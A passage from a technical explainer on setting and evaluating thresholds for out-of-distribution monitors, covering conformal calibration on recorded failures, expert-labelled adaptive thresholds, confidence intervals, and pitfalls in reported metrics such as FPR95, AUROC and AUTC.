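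If the checks overlap a lot, calibrating the combined decision is less wasteful. The monitor can use the smallest of the four p-values as a new score, with low values now counting as unusual, and the threshold can be set to flag 1% of a fresh set of normal inputs. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) instead applies a procedure modelled on Benjamini–Hochberg to the p-values that several scores give one input.

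Whether an extra check is worth its false alarms depends on what it catches that the other checks miss. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) combines two robot monitors, one for erratic behaviour and one for lack of progress, and raises an alarm if either does. Together they detected 96% of failures with 14% false alarms. *ReAP* (2026) compared this "or" rule with an "and" rule, which requires both monitors to raise an alarm, over 150 runs with each of two robot models. The "or" rule caught 21 more failures with 15 more false alarms for one model, and 13 more failures with two more false alarms for the other.

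Combining checks with "and", so that an alarm requires all of them to flag the input, lowers the FPR and raises the FNR. If two independent checks each flag 1% of normal inputs and 64% of OOD inputs, requiring both gives an FPR of 0.01% and a detection rate of 41%. *From Correlation to Cause* gives the practical rule that "or" helps when the checks miss different inputs, and "and" helps when they raise false alarms on different inputs. Normal data can show whether the checks raise different false alarms, but finding out whether they miss different inputs requires OOD examples.

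## Setting the threshold to limit missed detections

Setting a threshold from normal data alone does not control the false negative rate. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, point out that on OpenOOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images can miss 60% to 96% of OOD images.

A designer cannot work out a threshold's FNR from normal data alone, however much there is. Suppose normal scores follow N(0,1), and OOD scores could follow either N(4,1) or the same N(0,1). The normal data look the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only normal data gives the same threshold. If that threshold has an FPR of 5%, the FNR is about 1% in the first case and 95% in the second. To guarantee an FNR of 5% in both cases, the monitor would have to flag 95% of all normal inputs.

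To set a useful limit on the false negative rate, a designer needs examples of the inputs the monitor should flag, or assumptions about them. The designer can get examples by anticipating threats before deployment, by recording failures, or by asking experts to label inputs during use.

### Tuning on known threats

A designer who knows that a system will operate in fog can include foggy images in the data used to choose the threshold. Dang and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps. They judged monitors by the model-error target, so a "threat" in their study is a source of images on which the network may be wrong.

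They used the same three sets of normal images as Guérin and colleagues, two network designs and four of the same scores, which gave 24 monitors. Each monitor again faced nine threats, three each of new classes, changed conditions and adversarial attacks. For each threat, they chose the threshold on four different tuning sets:

- normal images only;
- normal images and the threat that the monitor would meet in the test;
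- normal images and the eight other threats;
- normal images and all nine threats.

The test always used fresh normal images and fresh images from one threat. Even the tuning set without threats contained images to flag, because the networks misclassified 7% to 27% of normal test images.

Choosing a threshold this way also requires a measure to maximise. Dang and colleagues first tried F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In 116 of the 864 runs, the resulting threshold rejected every test input. They attributed this to tuning sets with very unequal numbers of right and wrong predictions. For example, suppose 700 of 1,000 predictions in a tuning set are wrong. Flagging all of them gives a precision of 70% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 82%. A monitor with an FPR and an FNR of 25% has an F1 of only 81%, so maximising F1 would select the useless monitor that flags everything.

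They tried two remedies. One was to repeat examples from the smaller group until the tuning set was better balanced, and then maximise F1. The other was to maximise the geometric mean of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts:

g-mean = √((1 − FNR) × (1 − FPR))

The g-mean is zero for a monitor that flags everything, and it doesn't depend on the proportions of right and wrong predictions. In the comparison, thresholds chosen with balanced F1 caught more errors but raised more false alarms than those chosen with the g-mean.

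Tuning the threshold only on the threat that the monitor later encountered worked best. Adding the other eight threats to the tuning set made the results worse. Tuning on all nine threats was not significantly different from tuning on those eight alone, apparently because they diluted the effect of the encountered threat.

A designer who doesn't know the threat can set the threshold using normal images alone or normal images plus unrelated threats. Adding unrelated threats helped when the threshold was chosen by balanced F1 and hurt when it was chosen by the g-mean. Dang and colleagues therefore compared balanced F1 with unrelated threats against the g-mean with normal images alone. The second combination gave higher g-means in the test and no significant difference in F1, so they recommend it when the threat is unknown.

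One of their cases shows how unrelated threats can mislead. It uses a Mahalanobis distance monitor on CIFAR-10, with an adversarial attack as the threat. The table gives the error rates after maximising the g-mean.

| Tuning set | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images only | 31.9% | 9.1% |
| Normal images and this attack | 28.7% | 12.1% |
| Normal images and the other eight threats | 15.7% | 38.7% |

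The other threats included many altered images that had high OOD scores but that the network still classified correctly. The tuning procedure raised the threshold to avoid rejecting these images, and the monitor then missed nearly two fifths of the errors in the test. Dang and colleagues chose this case because the tuning sets gave unusually different results, so the gap is not typical.

They also compared the g-mean thresholds with the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of correct predictions. With all four tuning sets, the g-mean thresholds caught more errors and had higher F1 and g-mean scores, while the usual threshold had better precision and specificity. The higher g-mean is expected, since the thresholds were chosen to maximise it. Such a threshold may also produce a false alarm rate far above what a system can tolerate, such as the 31.9% in the table. The g-mean weights both error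 rates equally regardless of the cost of each error, so a designer who knows the costs and the base rate should use the expected-cost rule instead.

These comparisons are based on how the methods ranked across 216 cases, so they show which method did better but not by how much. They still cast doubt on many published results, because researchers often tune a monitor on half of a threat's images and test it on the other half. A deployed monitor that encounters an unforeseen threat will probably do worse than such a test suggests.

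### Calibrating on recorded failures

Tuning finds a threshold that did well on past examples but gives no guarantee about future ones. A guarantee is possible if the designer has recorded some failures and can assume that future failures will resemble them.

Suppose there are *n* recorded failures, each with the score that the monitor gave it. The monitor raises an alarm whenever a new score is at least as high as the lowest of these *n* scores. The monitor misses the next failure only if its score is the lowest of all *n* + 1. If that failure is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the argument behind conformal p-values gives

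P(no alarm | failure) ≤ 1 / (*n* + 1)

Limiting the average miss rate to 5% requires at least 19 recorded failures, and limiting it to 1% requires at least 99. With more failures than the minimum, the designer can set the threshold at the *k*th lowest of the *n* failure scores, which misses at most *k* / (*n* + 1) of new failures on average.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) developed the method for robots and driver warnings in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. In their driving example, a simulator predicts where nearby cars will go, and the system warns the driver if the predicted distance to the nearest car is too small. A situation counts as dangerous if the true distance would fall below a set limit if no warning were given. The guarantee holds no matter how poor the simulator is, but a poor simulator causes more false alarms. In many of their tests, fewer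 than 1% of safe situations triggered a warning.

The calibrated threshold can meet such a strict limit with so few failures only because its guarantee, like the one for normal data, holds on average over calibration sets. With 19 failures, the realised FNR exceeds 10% for about one set in seven. This guarantee is weaker than a high-confidence limit on the FNR of a fixed monitor. Luo and colleagues note that if a fixed monitor catches all of 30 dangerous situations, nobody can conclude with high confidence that its FNR is below 5%, because a monitor with an FNR of exactly 5% would catch all 30 about 21% of the time.

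A designer who wants 95% confidence in the threshold actually deployed needs about three times as many failures.

| Limit on the FNR | Failures needed for an average guarantee | Failures needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

Misses may also come in clusters, because dangerous moments on the same drive are not independent of each other, although each alone may be exchangeable with the calibration data. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but could matter to a company with a large fleet. They found that misses were not highly correlated on two real driving datasets.

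The method doesn't limit false alarms, and a weak score can make them very frequent. If normal scores follow N(0,1) and failures follow N(2,1), an FNR of 5% requires a threshold of about 0.36, which flags 36% of normal inputs. Lowering the FNR to 1% raises that share to 63%.

Using safe examples as well as unsafe ones can reduce false alarms. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrated two versions of a warning system for a simulated quadcopter, one on 25 unsafe flights alone and one on the same flights plus safe ones. Both versions stayed within the limit on missed detections, but the one that used safe flights raised fewer false alarms.

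### A taxiing aircraft with a calibrated monitor

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, adapted this calibration to a monitor that checks a whole run. In their main test, a simulated aircraft taxis down a runway while a network estimates its position and heading from camera images. The network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the aircraft also encounters rain, snow, darkness and blurred images. A failure is an estimate that is off by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. The OOD score comes from an autoencoder, a second network that compresses and then reconstructs each image. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar images badly.

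Because consecutive images are so similar, Sinha and colleagues take only one score from each failed run, recorded when the estimate first goes wrong. These scores are exchangeable if the runs are independent. In use, the monitor checks every image, and a miss means it has raised no alarm by the time the estimate first goes wrong.

They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. On average, a third of the runs included bad conditions, so the 100 runs would supply at most about 33 failures, enough for a limit of roughly 3%. The FNR stayed within the limit at every setting they tried. The FPR, the share of runs without a failure in which the aircraft braked anyway, was close to zero even with a limit of 5%.

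After an alarm, the aircraft brakes to a stop. More generally, the controller plans two routes at every step, one towards the goal and one to a safe state that it can reach without the camera. Both routes begin with the same move, so the safe one is still available if the monitor raises an alarm at the next step. In a separate simulation, a drone that planned its emergency landing only after losing its vision came down on a road, while one that had planned ahead did not. Because the controller has a safe route to follow after an alarm, limiting missed detections also limits accidents. With missed detections limited to 10%, the aircraft never left the runway in the tests. In more than 80% of the runs in which it braked, it would otherwise have left the runway.

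The guarantee weakens if deployment differs from calibration. Sinha and colleagues prove that

FNR ≤ *δ* + 1 / (*n* + 1) + *d*

where *δ* is the chosen tolerance, *n* is the number of recorded failures and *d* is the total variation distance between failures in calibration and failures in deployment. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

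Suppose the first two terms add up to 5%, and in deployment a fifth of the failures are of an entirely new kind. The distance is then 0.2 and the bound rises to 25%. This is close to the true worst case of 24%, which occurs if the monitor misses 5% of the familiar failures and all of the new ones.

In practice nobody knows *d*, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it has no tight bound without further assumptions. In their experiment, they made *d* zero by drawing the calibration and test runs from the same mix of weather and using the same controller for both. During calibration, the simulator supplied the true position, so the aircraft braked as soon as the network's estimate went wrong. An operator could approximate this with trial runs at a new airport, but the guarantee would not cover conditions absent from the trials.

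### Learning from expert labels during use

Recorded failures may be out of date or unavailable before deployment. Vishwakarma and colleagues propose collecting the examples while the system runs, in settings where a person can examine whatever the monitor flags. Their main example is a model that reads brain scans and sends unfamiliar ones to a specialist.

They count normal inputs as positive, so the "false positive" in their title is a false negative here. With their terms and scores reversed to match the usage here, the procedure is as follows:

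1. Start with a threshold so low that the monitor flags everything.
2. Have an expert label every flagged input as normal or OOD. The expert also labels a random share *p* of the accepted inputs, 20% in their experiments.
3. For each possible threshold, estimate the FNR from the OOD inputs found so far and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Use the highest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin stays within the limit. If there is none, keep flagging everything.
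5. Repeat from step 2 with the next input.

The random sample is needed because the flagged inputs include none of the OOD inputs the monitor missed. With a 20% sample, each OOD input found among the accepted inputs represents about five. Suppose that, while the threshold stayed fixed, the experts found 380 OOD inputs among the flagged inputs and 4 in the random sample. Those 4 represent about 20 misses, so the estimated FNR is 20 / (380 + 20) = 5%. If any margin is added to this estimate, the threshold violates a 5% limit.

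The margin has to hold at every threshold and every moment at once, because the procedure checks the data after each input and moves the threshold in response. In the experiments it was

0.5 × √((*c* / *N*) × (ln ln(0.75 *cN*) + ln(1 / *δ*)))

where *N* is the number of OOD inputs found so far and *δ* is the nominal probability that the margin fails, which they set at 0.2. The factor *c* is 1 while the monitor flags everything and grows with the share of OOD inputs that come from the random sample.

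The system therefore begins with a long period in which experts label everything. The table gives the average waiting time in simulations with an FNR limit of 5%. The last column shows how long the threshold took to settle at a value that kept the true FNR within one percentage point of the limit.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Inputs before the monitor first accepts any | Inputs before the threshold settles |
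|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 40,240 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 50,748 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 53,971 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 93,011 |

In every row, the first wait corresponds to about 350 OOD inputs, roughly the number the formula gives for a 5% margin. At a base rate of 0.1%, experts would have to label about 350,000 inputs before the monitor could accept any.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula uses smaller constants than the margin proved by Vishwakarma and colleagues. They considered the proved margin too pessimistic and chose the smaller constants by simulating coin tosses. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, the proved margin would require roughly 17,000 OOD inputs instead of 350. Experiments support the smaller margin but don't prove that it guarantees the limit. In tests on simulated scores and on CIFAR-10, it kept the FNR within 5%, while the usual fixed threshold exceeded 5% throughout.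 Leaving out the margin also led to violations.

### Updating the score as well as the threshold

If the score separates normal and OOD inputs poorly, a strict limit on misses forces the monitor to flag many normal inputs indefinitely. *ASAT* (adaptive scoring and adaptive thresholding; Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses the experts' labels to improve the score too. Once enough new OOD inputs have accumulated, the system trains a small network on the main model's features to separate them from stored normal data. It switches to the new score only if doing so would let the monitor accept clearly more normal inputs, and then recalculates the threshold.

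On CIFAR-10, ASAT and threshold-only adjustment both started from the energy score and kept the FNR below 5%. The share of normal images accepted was eventually more than 40% higher with ASAT, but ASAT took longer to begin accepting images because its changing score needs a wider margin.

Yamada and colleagues also varied the limit in a simulation of 100,000 inputs, 20% of them OOD.

| Limit on the FNR | Inputs before the monitor first accepts any | FNR at the end | FPR at the end | Lowest possible FPR at the limit |
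|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66,004 | 0.2% | 50.4% | 28.9% |
| 5% | 2,534 | 4.2% | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 672 | 9.0% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 209 | 19.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Cutting the limit from 5% to 1% multiplies the wait by 26, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of OOD inputs. The 66,004 inputs contain about 13,200 OOD ones, whereas 99 failures would be enough for a 1% guarantee on average. Most of the difference comes from requiring the margin to hold at all times and all thresholds.

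Experts also still have a lot to label after the first wait. With a 5% limit, they labelled about 46,000 of the 100,000 inputs. Checking 5% of the accepted inputs instead of 20% reduced this to about 36,000. A hospital might find the method worthwhile if specialists would otherwise read every scan, but it is of little use to a car that has to react within a second.

The proof for ASAT covers a more cautious version than the one Yamada and colleagues tested. In the proved version, each new score's threshold comes only from OOD inputs labelled after that score was trained. The tested version uses the same inputs for training and calibration, which usually makes a monitor look better than it is. It still stayed within the limit, and Yamada and colleagues leave open why. They assume the experts make no mistakes, and they tested new classes but not changed conditions.

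### When a new kind of OOD input appears

All these methods estimate the miss rate from known OOD examples, so a new kind of OOD input can push the actual rate above the limit. Suppose in-distribution scores follow N(0,1), known OOD scores follow N(2,1), and scores for a new kind of OOD input follow N(1,1).

| How the designer sets the threshold | Threshold | FPR | FNR, known kind | FNR, new kind |
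|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% FPR on normal data | 1.645 | 5% | 36% | 74% |
| Highest g-mean on the known kind | 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| 5% FNR on the known kind | 0.36 | 36% | 5% | 26% |

Limiting the FNR on known inputs also reduces missed detections on the new kind of input here, but only because it lowers the threshold. The 5% limit no longer holds, and a monitor tuned or calibrated before deployment cannot detect the violation.

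Expert labels can reveal a change in the OOD inputs, though with a delay. Vishwakarma and colleagues conclude that the inputs have changed when the estimated FNR minus the margin exceeds the limit. If the estimate includes all past labels, old examples can mask the change for a long time, so they use only the most recent labels, for example those for the last 5,000 OOD inputs. If 20% of all inputs are OOD, that window covers about 25,000 inputs. A smaller window detects changes sooner, but its margin stays wider, so the monitor flags more normal inputs.

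After detecting a change, the system can discard its old examples and flag every input again. This immediately reduces the FNR to zero but requires another long period of labelling. The proof covers only OOD inputs that don't change, so it gives no guarantee about how many the monitor misses before it detects the change.

ASAT is more exposed to such changes because it has trained its score on the earlier kind of OOD image. When Yamada and colleagues switched the OOD images from photographs of places to CIFAR-100, ASAT exceeded the limit by more than the version with a fixed score did. It recovered quickly and afterwards accepted more normal images. Changes in the other direction, from OOD images that resembled the normal ones to ones that were easier to recognise, caused no violation.

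If one kind of OOD input makes up only 4% of the total, a monitor can also miss every example of it and still have an overall FNR below 5%. The designer can instead use a version of conformal prediction that guarantees a separate limit for each kind. For a 5% limit, this requires at least 19 recorded failures of each kind, and someone must have identified the kinds in advance.

### Training the model on the examples instead

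Dang and colleagues note that if designers knew which threats a network would meet, they would normally include them in its training. The paper's best results therefore depend on knowledge that designers would often have already used to train the model. That training might also remove the need for the monitor.

The objection is strongest when examples are plentiful and the model could learn to handle them. A designer with thousands of labelled foggy images, for example, should probably train on most of them. But the designer still has to hold some out to measure how often the new model fails and whether the monitor catches those failures. The monitor also has to be recalibrated on the new model's failures.

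When only a few examples of failures are available, it is often better to use them to calibrate the threshold than to train a network. Nineteen failures are enough to guarantee an average missed detection rate of at most 5%, whereas the runway network needed 40,000 images to learn its task in clear weather. Sinha and colleagues point out that the strength of their guarantee depends on the number of recorded failures and not on the size of the network.

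Training the monitor also uses up scarce data. In the quadcopter study, training a random forest, a standard type of classifier, left only 10 of the 25 unsafe flights for calibration. The lowest miss rate that 10 failures can guarantee on average is 1/11, or 9%, compared with 1/26, or 4%, for all 25. The study's nearest-neighbour method could use all 25 for both training and calibration, although *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* says it will not always beat standard classifiers.

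As a related shortcut, Yamada and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the experts' labels to separate normal from OOD images. It missed more than 5% of the OOD images, so training on the right examples doesn't by itself enforce a limit on missed detections. The result is not strong evidence against training, though, because the classifier chose the likelier label for each image and nobody had set its threshold to meet the limit.

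Training also can't fix some failures. Examples of a new class don't help a network with a fixed list of classes unless someone adds that class. In the worst simulated weather on the runway, the camera images showed almost nothing, so no amount of training would have let the network estimate the aircraft's position from them. Such images can still be used to train the monitor to recognize when to stop the aircraft.

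## Measuring both rates and reading published results

After choosing a threshold, the designer still has to measure how often the monitor errs at that threshold. This requires a labelled test set that was not used to build the score or set the threshold. The designer runs the monitor on this set and calculates the FPR and the FNR from the counts.

Both rates must be measured at the threshold the monitor will use. Trying many thresholds on the test set and reporting the best result makes the rates look better than they will be in use.

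### How precise the measured rates are

A test set is only a sample, so a second one of the same size would give somewhat different rates. A confidence interval shows how large this sampling error may be. If testers computed a 95% interval from each of many test sets, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For an observed rate *p* among *n* inputs, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

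(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

| Errors | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 false alarms in 10,000 normal inputs | 5% | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| 4 misses in 20 OOD inputs | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| 40 misses in 200 OOD inputs | 20% | 15% to 26% |
| 400 misses in 2,000 OOD inputs | 20% | 18% to 22% |

The test set in the running example, with 10,000 normal and 200 OOD inputs, therefore gives a precise FPR and a rough FNR. More normal inputs would not make the FNR more precise, because it is calculated only from OOD inputs. Halving the width of the confidence interval for either rate takes about four times as many inputs of the corresponding type.

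A test with no misses gives only an upper limit on the FNR, as with the 30 dangerous driving situations earlier. After 100 OOD inputs without a miss, the designer can be 95% confident that the FNR is below about 3% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%). In general, the 95% upper limit after *n* OOD inputs without a miss is about 3/*n*.

To show that the FNR is below 0.1%, a designer needs about 3,000 independent OOD inputs with no misses, about 4,700 with one miss, or about 6,300 with two. The model-error target can require more labelling. If the model is wrong on 3% of normal inputs, someone has to label about 100,000 of them to find 3,000 errors.

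Correlated inputs give a weaker bound on the FNR than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the 3,000 inputs are foggy video frames, 100 from each of 30 drives, and that misses on frames from the same drive have a correlation of 0.5. The frames then carry about as much information as 3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 59 independent ones, so even if the monitor has no misses, the designer can conclude only that the FNR is below about 5%. If there are some misses, the designer can estimate a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole drives with replacement and recalculating the rate each time.

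Comparing two monitors that ran on the same inputs requires a different calculation, because only the inputs on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose one misses 40 of 200 OOD inputs and the other misses 30, so that their separate confidence intervals overlap. If the first alone misses 12 inputs and the second alone misses 2, two equally good monitors would show a split at least this uneven only about 1% of the time. If those counts were 35 and 25, they would do so about a quarter of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

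Intervals cover sampling error and nothing else. A narrow interval from 10,000 foggy images says nothing about snow.

### The choice of OOD test sets

The tester's choice of inputs can change the FNR far more than sampling error does. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two monitors, ODIN and SNGP, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN uses the top class probability after adjusting the image and the network's outputs. SNGP comes from a network trained to preserve distances between inputs. The researchers set each monitor's threshold for an FPR of 5% and used the same threshold for every OOD set. The table shows the share of OOD images that each monitor missed.

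| Monitor | Tiny ImageNet (everyday photographs) | LSUN (scenes) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| SNGP | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Someone who tested only on Tiny ImageNet would choose ODIN. On SVHN, ODIN misses ten times as many images as SNGP.

Benchmarks often sort OOD sets by how closely they resemble the normal data. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) uses the categories from OpenOOD. Near-OOD data are similar to the normal data in content or style, and far-OOD data usually differ in both. One of its medical benchmarks uses a network that recognises instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. Videos of other operations with different instruments are near-OOD, and images of bowel polyps or eye surgery are far-OOD.

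Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also set a threshold where the FPR equalled the FNR on CIFAR-100, which looks more like CIFAR-10 than their other OOD sets do. For SNGP, both rates were 16.2% on CIFAR-100, and the same threshold missed only 0.8% to 3.2% of images from the three other sets.

ODIN did not follow this pattern. At its own CIFAR-100 threshold, it missed 19.6% of CIFAR-100, 17.0% of SVHN and 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet. SVHN's house numbers look nothing like animals and vehicles, yet ODIN missed them almost as often as CIFAR-100 images, so a tester can't infer the difficulty of an OOD set from its appearance alone.

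*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) argues that tests should concentrate on near-OOD data, because unfamiliar inputs that resemble the known classes are more likely to cause serious failures. It trains monitors with artificial outliers and tests them on four near-OOD tasks. At thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, these monitors accepted none of the images of unfamiliar dog breeds but 73% of the retinal images with unfamiliar diseases. Near-OOD tasks therefore also vary widely in difficulty. Far-OOD tests are still useful for systems that may receive blank or corrupted images because, as ODIN shows, a monitor can fail on inputs that look easy.

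Images of known classes under changed conditions need a separate test set. Gutbrod and colleagues put surgical images with smoke in their own category because the instruments in them belong to the known classes. They want to measure how well monitors detect such changes, whereas a later version of OpenOOD includes a setting that counts changed conditions as normal. Gutbrod and colleagues also found that the best monitors on everyday photographs were often not the best on medical images, which is a reason to test on data from the intended application.

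### Averages across test sets

Many papers report a single average across all their OOD sets. If a monitor misses 1% of the inputs in each of nine easy sets and 80% in one hard set, its average FNR is 8.9%, which doesn't match its rate on any of the sets. Adding a tenth easy set lowers the average to 8.2%, even though the monitor has not changed.

Weighting can change the figure even more. If each easy set has 1,000 images and the hard one has 100, pooling all the images gives an FNR of 1.9%. If the hard set has 10,000 instead, the pooled FNR is 43%. A weighting is right only if it matches the mix of OOD inputs in deployment, which is seldom known. Reporting each set separately lets readers apply their own weights and see the worst case.

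Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *What Information Matters?*, study networks that classify the items in a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. For one citation dataset, they report that their monitor flags 20.1 ± 10.7% of normal papers when its threshold catches 95% of OOD ones, averaged over three kinds of OOD data. The rate is 8.1% when the papers' features change and 23.3% when their links change, which leaves about 28.8% for new classes.

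The "± 10.7" is the standard deviation of those three rates. In the paper's results for single OOD sets, the same symbol shows the variation across three training runs. Neither is a confidence interval for the test set, so readers should check what "±" refers to before using it to judge whether a difference is due to chance.

### Two meanings of FPR95

Two ICML 2026 papers, one by Wang and colleagues and the other by Karzanov and Detyniecki, report FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. The two figures measure different errors because the papers treat different classes as positive.

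| What FPR95 means | How the threshold is set | In the terms used here |
|---|---|---|
| Share of normal inputs flagged | To catch 95% of OOD inputs | FPR when the FNR is 5% |
| Share of OOD inputs accepted | To accept 95% of normal inputs | FNR when the FPR is 5% |

Wang and colleagues use the first meaning, "the rate at which ID samples are misclassified as OOD". Karzanov and Detyniecki set the threshold so that "95% of in-distribution images are correctly identified as ID", which gives the second meaning.

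The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the second meaning. It defines FPR95 as "the fraction of OOD observations accepted as IND" and notes that other studies do the reverse. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) uses the second meaning too, because it calls normal inputs positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the monitor accepts.

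Some definitions mix the two conventions for which class is positive. Gutbrod and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive but describe their figure as "the FPR when 95 % of the ID data is correctly classified". Taken literally, that rate is always 5%, so a reader would have to check the code to learn which error they measured.

The difference can be large. Suppose normal scores follow N(0,1) and OOD scores follow a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 2.

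- To catch 95% of OOD inputs, the threshold must be 3 − 1.645 × 2 = −0.29. At that threshold, the monitor flags 61% of normal inputs.
- To accept 95% of normal inputs, the threshold must be 1.645. At that threshold, the monitor misses 25% of OOD inputs.

Both 61% and 25% are correct values of "FPR95" for this monitor. The 61% figure is high because OOD scores vary widely, and the threshold must be below the average normal score to catch the low-scoring OOD inputs.

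The choice of FPR95 definition can also reverse the ranking of two monitors. If OOD scores follow N(2,1) instead, FPR95 is 36% under both definitions. That is better than the first monitor's 61% under one definition but worse than its 25% under the other.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues illustrate the same problem with simulated detectors. Three of them have the same AUROC, 84.7%.

| Simulated detector | Normal inputs flagged when 95% of OOD inputs are caught | OOD inputs missed when 95% of normal inputs are accepted |
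|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61% | 46% |
| 8 | 46% | 80% |
| 9 | 63% | 54% |

Detector 8 is the best of the three by one figure and the worst by the other. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues conclude that reporting only one of the two figures can mislead.

For a designer setting a threshold from normal data, the share of OOD inputs missed at a 5% FPR is usually more useful, because the designer can find that threshold before deployment and apply it to every OOD set. The other version measures the false alarm rate when the monitor detects 95% of OOD inputs. It needs OOD examples to set the threshold, and benchmarks normally use a new threshold for each OOD set. Wang and colleagues describe FPR95 as independent of the threshold, but it would be more accurate to say that the test data determine the threshold.

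### Checking the denominator

When a paper gives the sizes of its test sets, readers can sometimes use division to work out which error a percentage measures. Karzanov and Detyniecki list 326 normal and 635 defective test images for a task with industrial objects. They report an FPR95 of 82.20% for the top class probability, which matches 522 of the 635 defective images but no whole number of the 326 normal ones. However, the 99.08% they report for another score, GradNorm, matches 323 of the 326 normal images but no whole number of the 635 defective ones.

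The same pattern appears in their results for retinal images. The figures for GradNorm and a score called ViM appear to be the share of normal images flagged, while those for the other standard scores appear to be the share of OOD images accepted. The table therefore seems to mix both meanings of FPR95 under one heading, which makes it unreliable for ranking GradNorm and ViM against the other scores.

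Denominators also show how much evidence supports a rate. The paper lists 856 images of unfamiliar dog breeds. However, the FPR95 values on dogs for its new method and the four closest competitors are 0%, 5%, 10%, 80% and 80%. These are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the methods were compared on only 20 OOD images. If so, the new method missed none of the 20 images, and its true miss rate could be as high as 14%.

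The paper also reports the AUPR, the area under a curve of precision against recall, which supports this reading. For a score that does no better than guessing, the AUPR equals the positive class's share of the test set. One experimental version of the dog monitor had an AUROC of 50%, no better than guessing, and an AUPR of 83.33%. A test set of 100 normal and 20 OOD images would give that AUPR if normal images are the positive class. A useless monitor can therefore have an AUPR above 80%, and readers can't interpret the figure without knowing which class is positive and what share of the test set it makes up.

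### What AUROC hides

Most papers on OOD detection report AUROC as their main result. Cai and colleagues define it as the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, counting a tie as half. It also equals the average detection rate over all FPRs from 0% to 100%. The detection rate at an FPR of 60% therefore counts as much as the rate at 1%, although few systems could operate with a monitor that rejects 60% of normal inputs.

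Two monitors with the same AUROC can therefore be very different in use. Consider two with an AUROC of 80%:

- Monitor A gives 60% of OOD inputs higher scores than any normal input and can't distinguish the other 40% from normal inputs.
- Monitor B gives every OOD input a higher score than 80% of normal inputs but a lower score than the remaining 20%.

At a false positive rate of 5%, monitor A misses 38% of out-of-distribution inputs and monitor B misses all of them. Monitor B detects no out-of-distribution inputs until its false positive rate reaches 20%, and beyond that it detects all of them.

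Weak monitors can look better by AUROC than they would in use. Cai and colleagues tested the GPN detector on artificial graphs with new classes, and its AUROC was 61.1%. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal items, it missed 91.6% of OOD ones, only slightly better than the 95% that random alarms would have missed.

When AUROC is near 100%, a small difference in it can correspond to a large difference in error rates. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues changed how a CIFAR-10 network was trained, and its AUROC on SVHN rose from 95.9% to 97.5%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the share of OOD images it accepted fell from 30.5% to 16.3%. The test used only one OOD set, so it does not show that the gain would carry over to others.

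AUROC also does not depend on the base rate. Wang and colleagues warn that it can make a monitor look too good when OOD inputs are rare, and recommend AUPR for such cases. If OOD is the positive class, AUPR reflects how false alarms lower precision when OOD inputs are rare, but only at the test set's base rate. Cai and colleagues therefore report AUPR separately for each share of OOD inputs. A designer who knows the FPR and FNR at the chosen threshold can calculate precision for any base rate.

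AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show whether someone could find a good threshold in advance. Even when AUROC is 100%, the gap between the normal and OOD scores can be narrow or wide.

### AUTC

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a measure that rewards wide separation, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1. The tester takes their plot of both error rates against the threshold, finds the area under each curve and averages the two:

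AUTC = (area under the FPR curve + area under the FNR curve) / 2

A lower AUTC is better. A monitor that scores every normal input 0 and every OOD input 1 has an AUTC of 0, and one that cannot distinguish them has an AUTC of 0.5.

AUTC has a simpler form. The area under the FPR curve equals the average score of normal inputs, and the area under the FNR curve equals one minus the average score of OOD inputs. Therefore

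AUTC = (1 + average normal score − average OOD score) / 2

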